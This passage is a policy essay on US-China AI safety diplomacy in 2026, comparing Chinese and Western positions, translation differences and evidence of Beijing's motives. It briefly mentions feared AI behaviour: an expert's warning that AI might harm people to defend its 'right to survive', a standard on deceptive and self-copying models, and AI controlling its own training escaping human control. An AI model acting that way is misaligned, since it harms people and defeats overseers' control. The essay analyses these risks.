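Some Chinese warnings about AI catastrophe come from outside the scientific community. CICIR, a think tank with links to China's Ministry of State Security, published its essay on the day Trump arrived in Beijing in May 2026. According to aisafetychina, the essay warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological, financial, social and other crises, and cited Anthropic's Mythos as an example of how fast AI was advancing. It also placed AI within the wider aim of "constructive strategic stability" between the two powers. The essay therefore combines Beijing's preferred description of the relationship with a fear that many Western proponents of talks share.

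Some Chinese experts also want checks to come before trust. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary from Tsinghua's CISS, Dong asks scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work out what evidence a developer should provide before deploying a system. Independent checks would have to protect trade secrets and the model's weights. Dong's position is close to the Western argument that verification can partly substitute for trust.

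The simple contrast fits Chinese sceptics of the talks better than it fits many who support them. Chen Xia, a columnist in Shandong, expected the September talks to produce only "a handful of toothless risk management clauses", according to Asia Times. He thought China's real concerns were access to technology and relief from export controls, and that Washington would concede neither. He also suspected that Trump wanted a success before the November elections, and predicted that American efforts to contain China would become more obvious afterwards.

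Events have partly supported Chen. The September agreement did not loosen chip controls, and a new chip rule followed less than two weeks after the elections. But the incident channel could still become useful if the two governments agree on a procedure.

Lu Chuanying of Tongji University is suspicious for a different reason. In *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* (East View Press), he describes American lobbying against Chinese AI companies as a tool for separating the two economies. Someone who believes this could still support talks, but would probably suspect that some American safety concerns were commercially motivated.

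### Trump, AI companies and European multilateralists

On the American side, Trump fits the contrast worst. At both the September and November summits, Xi wanted AI kept under human control while Trump resisted restrictions, according to The Business Times' *'Under human control': Xi urges AI safeguards at White House summit* (2026) and Euronews.

Trump objects to global AI rules largely on grounds of sovereignty and development. His administration does not want an international body to restrict American companies, and it expects AI to make the country richer. The United States sent a White House adviser, Katie Strickland, to the UN's July 2026 meeting on AI governance, where she talked about adoption, economic growth and protecting liberty, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. Chinese officials also want wide adoption and growth. The main difference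 is that they present development as every country's right, while Trump wants the United States to stay ahead.

This also explains how his administration can reject global rules and still negotiate an incident channel. The government would be expected to share information in an emergency, but the channel would not restrict what OpenAI may build. If the talks turned to limits on training or release, the administration would find it much harder to hold both positions.

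Several American AI companies are closer than the US president to the view that talks are needed to prevent a catastrophe. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has asked the UN Security Council for shared commitments, and OpenAI's chief scientist wants developers to adopt common limits. But Anthropic supports chip controls as well as shared rules, so it wants China to cooperate on safety while having fewer chips.

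Other Western proponents prefer multilateral bodies to a bargain between two powers. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, signed the Venice statement alongside the scientists. She belongs to The Elders, a group of former leaders who published a declaration on AI governance in March 2026. The declaration's supporters, who include Nobel laureates, AI experts and former heads of government, called the UN's role indispensable and rejected the idea that geopolitical competition matters more than public safety.

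A Chinese diplomat could agree with most of that. But the same people also want AI safety to cover mass surveillance, discrimination and the loss of civil liberties, as well as data centres' use of water and electricity. Beijing would probably resist a UN process that examined Chinese surveillance. So Europeans and Chinese officials can agree that the UN should make the rules but disagree about what the rules should say.

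### Do Chinese experts say something different in English?

Xiao Qian's essay for *Foreign Policy* allows a fairly direct comparison, because Xiao's institute published the English text with a Chinese translation. The two versions make the same argument, with a few differences:

| English version | Chinese version |
|---|---|
| The headline mentions "mutual distrust" | The headline mentions "pragmatic cooperation" beyond competition |
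| It is "remarkable" that the two powers went two years without official talks | The gap has attracted the world's attention |
| The first category of risk is misuse "by nonstate actors" | The first category is misuse of AI technology |
| Quotes Xi and the chair's statement from the Shanghai conference | Also mentions the foreign ministry's similar wording |

The third difference matters most because it may explain why Xiao puts the voluntary "negative lists" in this category. In Chinese, the category can include misuse by governments, which might follow such a list. An American official who read only the English could miss that Xiao's proposal might restrict American cyber operations. But the Chinese text also mentions "nonstate actors" further down, so the translator may just have shortened the category's name.

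The Chinese version is a little more polite about both governments' failure to talk, but it keeps the criticism that Beijing has not published a clear agenda. Xiao's institute would have removed that criticism if it had wanted to hide it from Chinese readers. Comparing the two versions is a limited test, because the Chinese text is labelled as a translation for reference and appears beside the original. An essay Xiao had written separately for Chinese officials would be a better comparison.

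Small differences between the English and Chinese texts of the IDAIS statements can easily mislead. The English text of the Ditchley statement warned that AI "may" pose an existential risk, but the Chinese text used *jiang*, which normally means "will", making it more alarming. The London statement warned in English of "trillions of dollars and millions of lives" at stake, while the Chinese text refers to hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. There is no obvious political reason to lower the dollar figure and raise the number of lives, so these are probably translation mistakes. The Ditchley difference may be one too.

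Remarks to a purely domestic audience are better evidence. Logogram points out that most of the remarks it collected from Huang, Zhou and Zhang Bo were in Chinese, often in speeches given to Chinese audiences and not promoted abroad. Such remarks would be a very inefficient way to deceive foreigners. Xue Lan, who has signed joint statements with Western scientists, also told the *People's Daily* that loss of control worries him most. In July 2026, the Fudan centre where Cai works published a Chinese-language report by Yang Qingfeng and others on risks in the age of superintelligence, so the centre does not discuss this subject only with foreigners.

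The available evidence suggests that Chinese experts change their emphasis for foreigners more than they invent a concern about AI risk for them. Even so, what they say in Chinese may not be sincere. Experts avoid contradicting the Communist Party's settled positions, and according to Logogram, some may discuss AI safety partly to join an international group of far-sighted scientists.

### Did Beijing become worried as its models improved?

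Chinese leaders have recently given AI safety more attention. In DigiChina's forum, Xiaomeng Lu notes that the topic used to come near the end of their speeches, often in a brief list of governance issues. In July 2026 Xi discussed it at some length twice within days, first at a national science conference and then in Shanghai. Lu links the change to China's improved models and its wish to lead on AI, which includes reassuring the countries where it wants people to use Chinese products.

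Better models could also make officials sincerely afraid, because a government has more reason to worry about a dangerous system when its own companies might build one. American interest grew similarly, as Mythos and other powerful models helped to interest Bessent in the subject. We therefore cannot tell from the timing of Xi's speeches whether he is more interested in safety or in foreign opinion.

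Timing is more informative about experts, because some of their concerns came before Chinese models had made much progress, so that progress cannot easily explain them. Wasil and Durgin quote Fang Bingxing, best known for helping to build China's internet censorship system, warning in 2020 that AI might harm people to defend its own "right to survive". The Chinese standard that warns of deceptive and self-copying models dates from 2024, the year Wasil and Durgin described most Chinese language models as well behind American ones.

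Experts may then have persuaded the leaders. Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist, briefed the Politburo on AI in April 2025. According to Concordia AI, he told the Shanghai conference three months later that AI that controlled its own training could move beyond human control. He also warned that countries rushing to deploy AI for a temporary advantage would probably weaken human oversight. Nobody outside the meeting knows whether he said this to the Politburo. Premier Li Qiang's speech at the same conference closely resembled his speech from a year before, so if the briefing changed the leaders' minds, the change took a while to appear in public.

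Lu's explanation probably accounts for much of the change in the leaders' tone, while sincere concern better explains why scientists and some standards officials raised the subject earlier. The same government, and even the same person, can have both motives.

### What evidence would tell the two motives apart?

More speeches about human control would not help much, because a leader could give them for either reason. Costly decisions would be more useful:

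| Situation | If Beijing mainly fears the danger | If Beijing mainly wants influence and customers |
|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model is competitive but might escape control | Regulators delay it | Regulators let the company release it |
| A safety measure is expensive and invisible to foreigners | The government pays for it | The government neglects it |
| Foreign governments lose interest in safety | Chinese work continues | Chinese work slows down |

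The last situation has partly occurred. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2025 that the new American administration was emphasising AI's opportunities over its safety, yet China's leaders went on to say more about safety. This slightly favours the explanation that China is motivated by fear. But America's shift in emphasis also gave China a chance to lead on safety, which would attract a government that mainly wanted influence.

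China's voluntary industry commitments are weaker evidence. By July 2025, 22 companies had signed the safety commitments that CAICT promotes. The revised text asked them to prevent risks in "frontier fields" without defining those risks, so a company could sign without changing much. The companies' public descriptions of what they were doing remained fairly general.

Delaying a competitive model would be more convincing evidence that Chinese regulators fear losing control of AI. DeepSeek and MiniMax have restricted some of their own releases, but there seems to be no public case of a Chinese regulator stopping a model because it might evade human control. Even if one did, regulators who kept the model from foreigners but let Chinese companies use it might only be protecting a commercial advantage. Fear of the model would be a much better explanation if they kept it from Chinese companies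 too.
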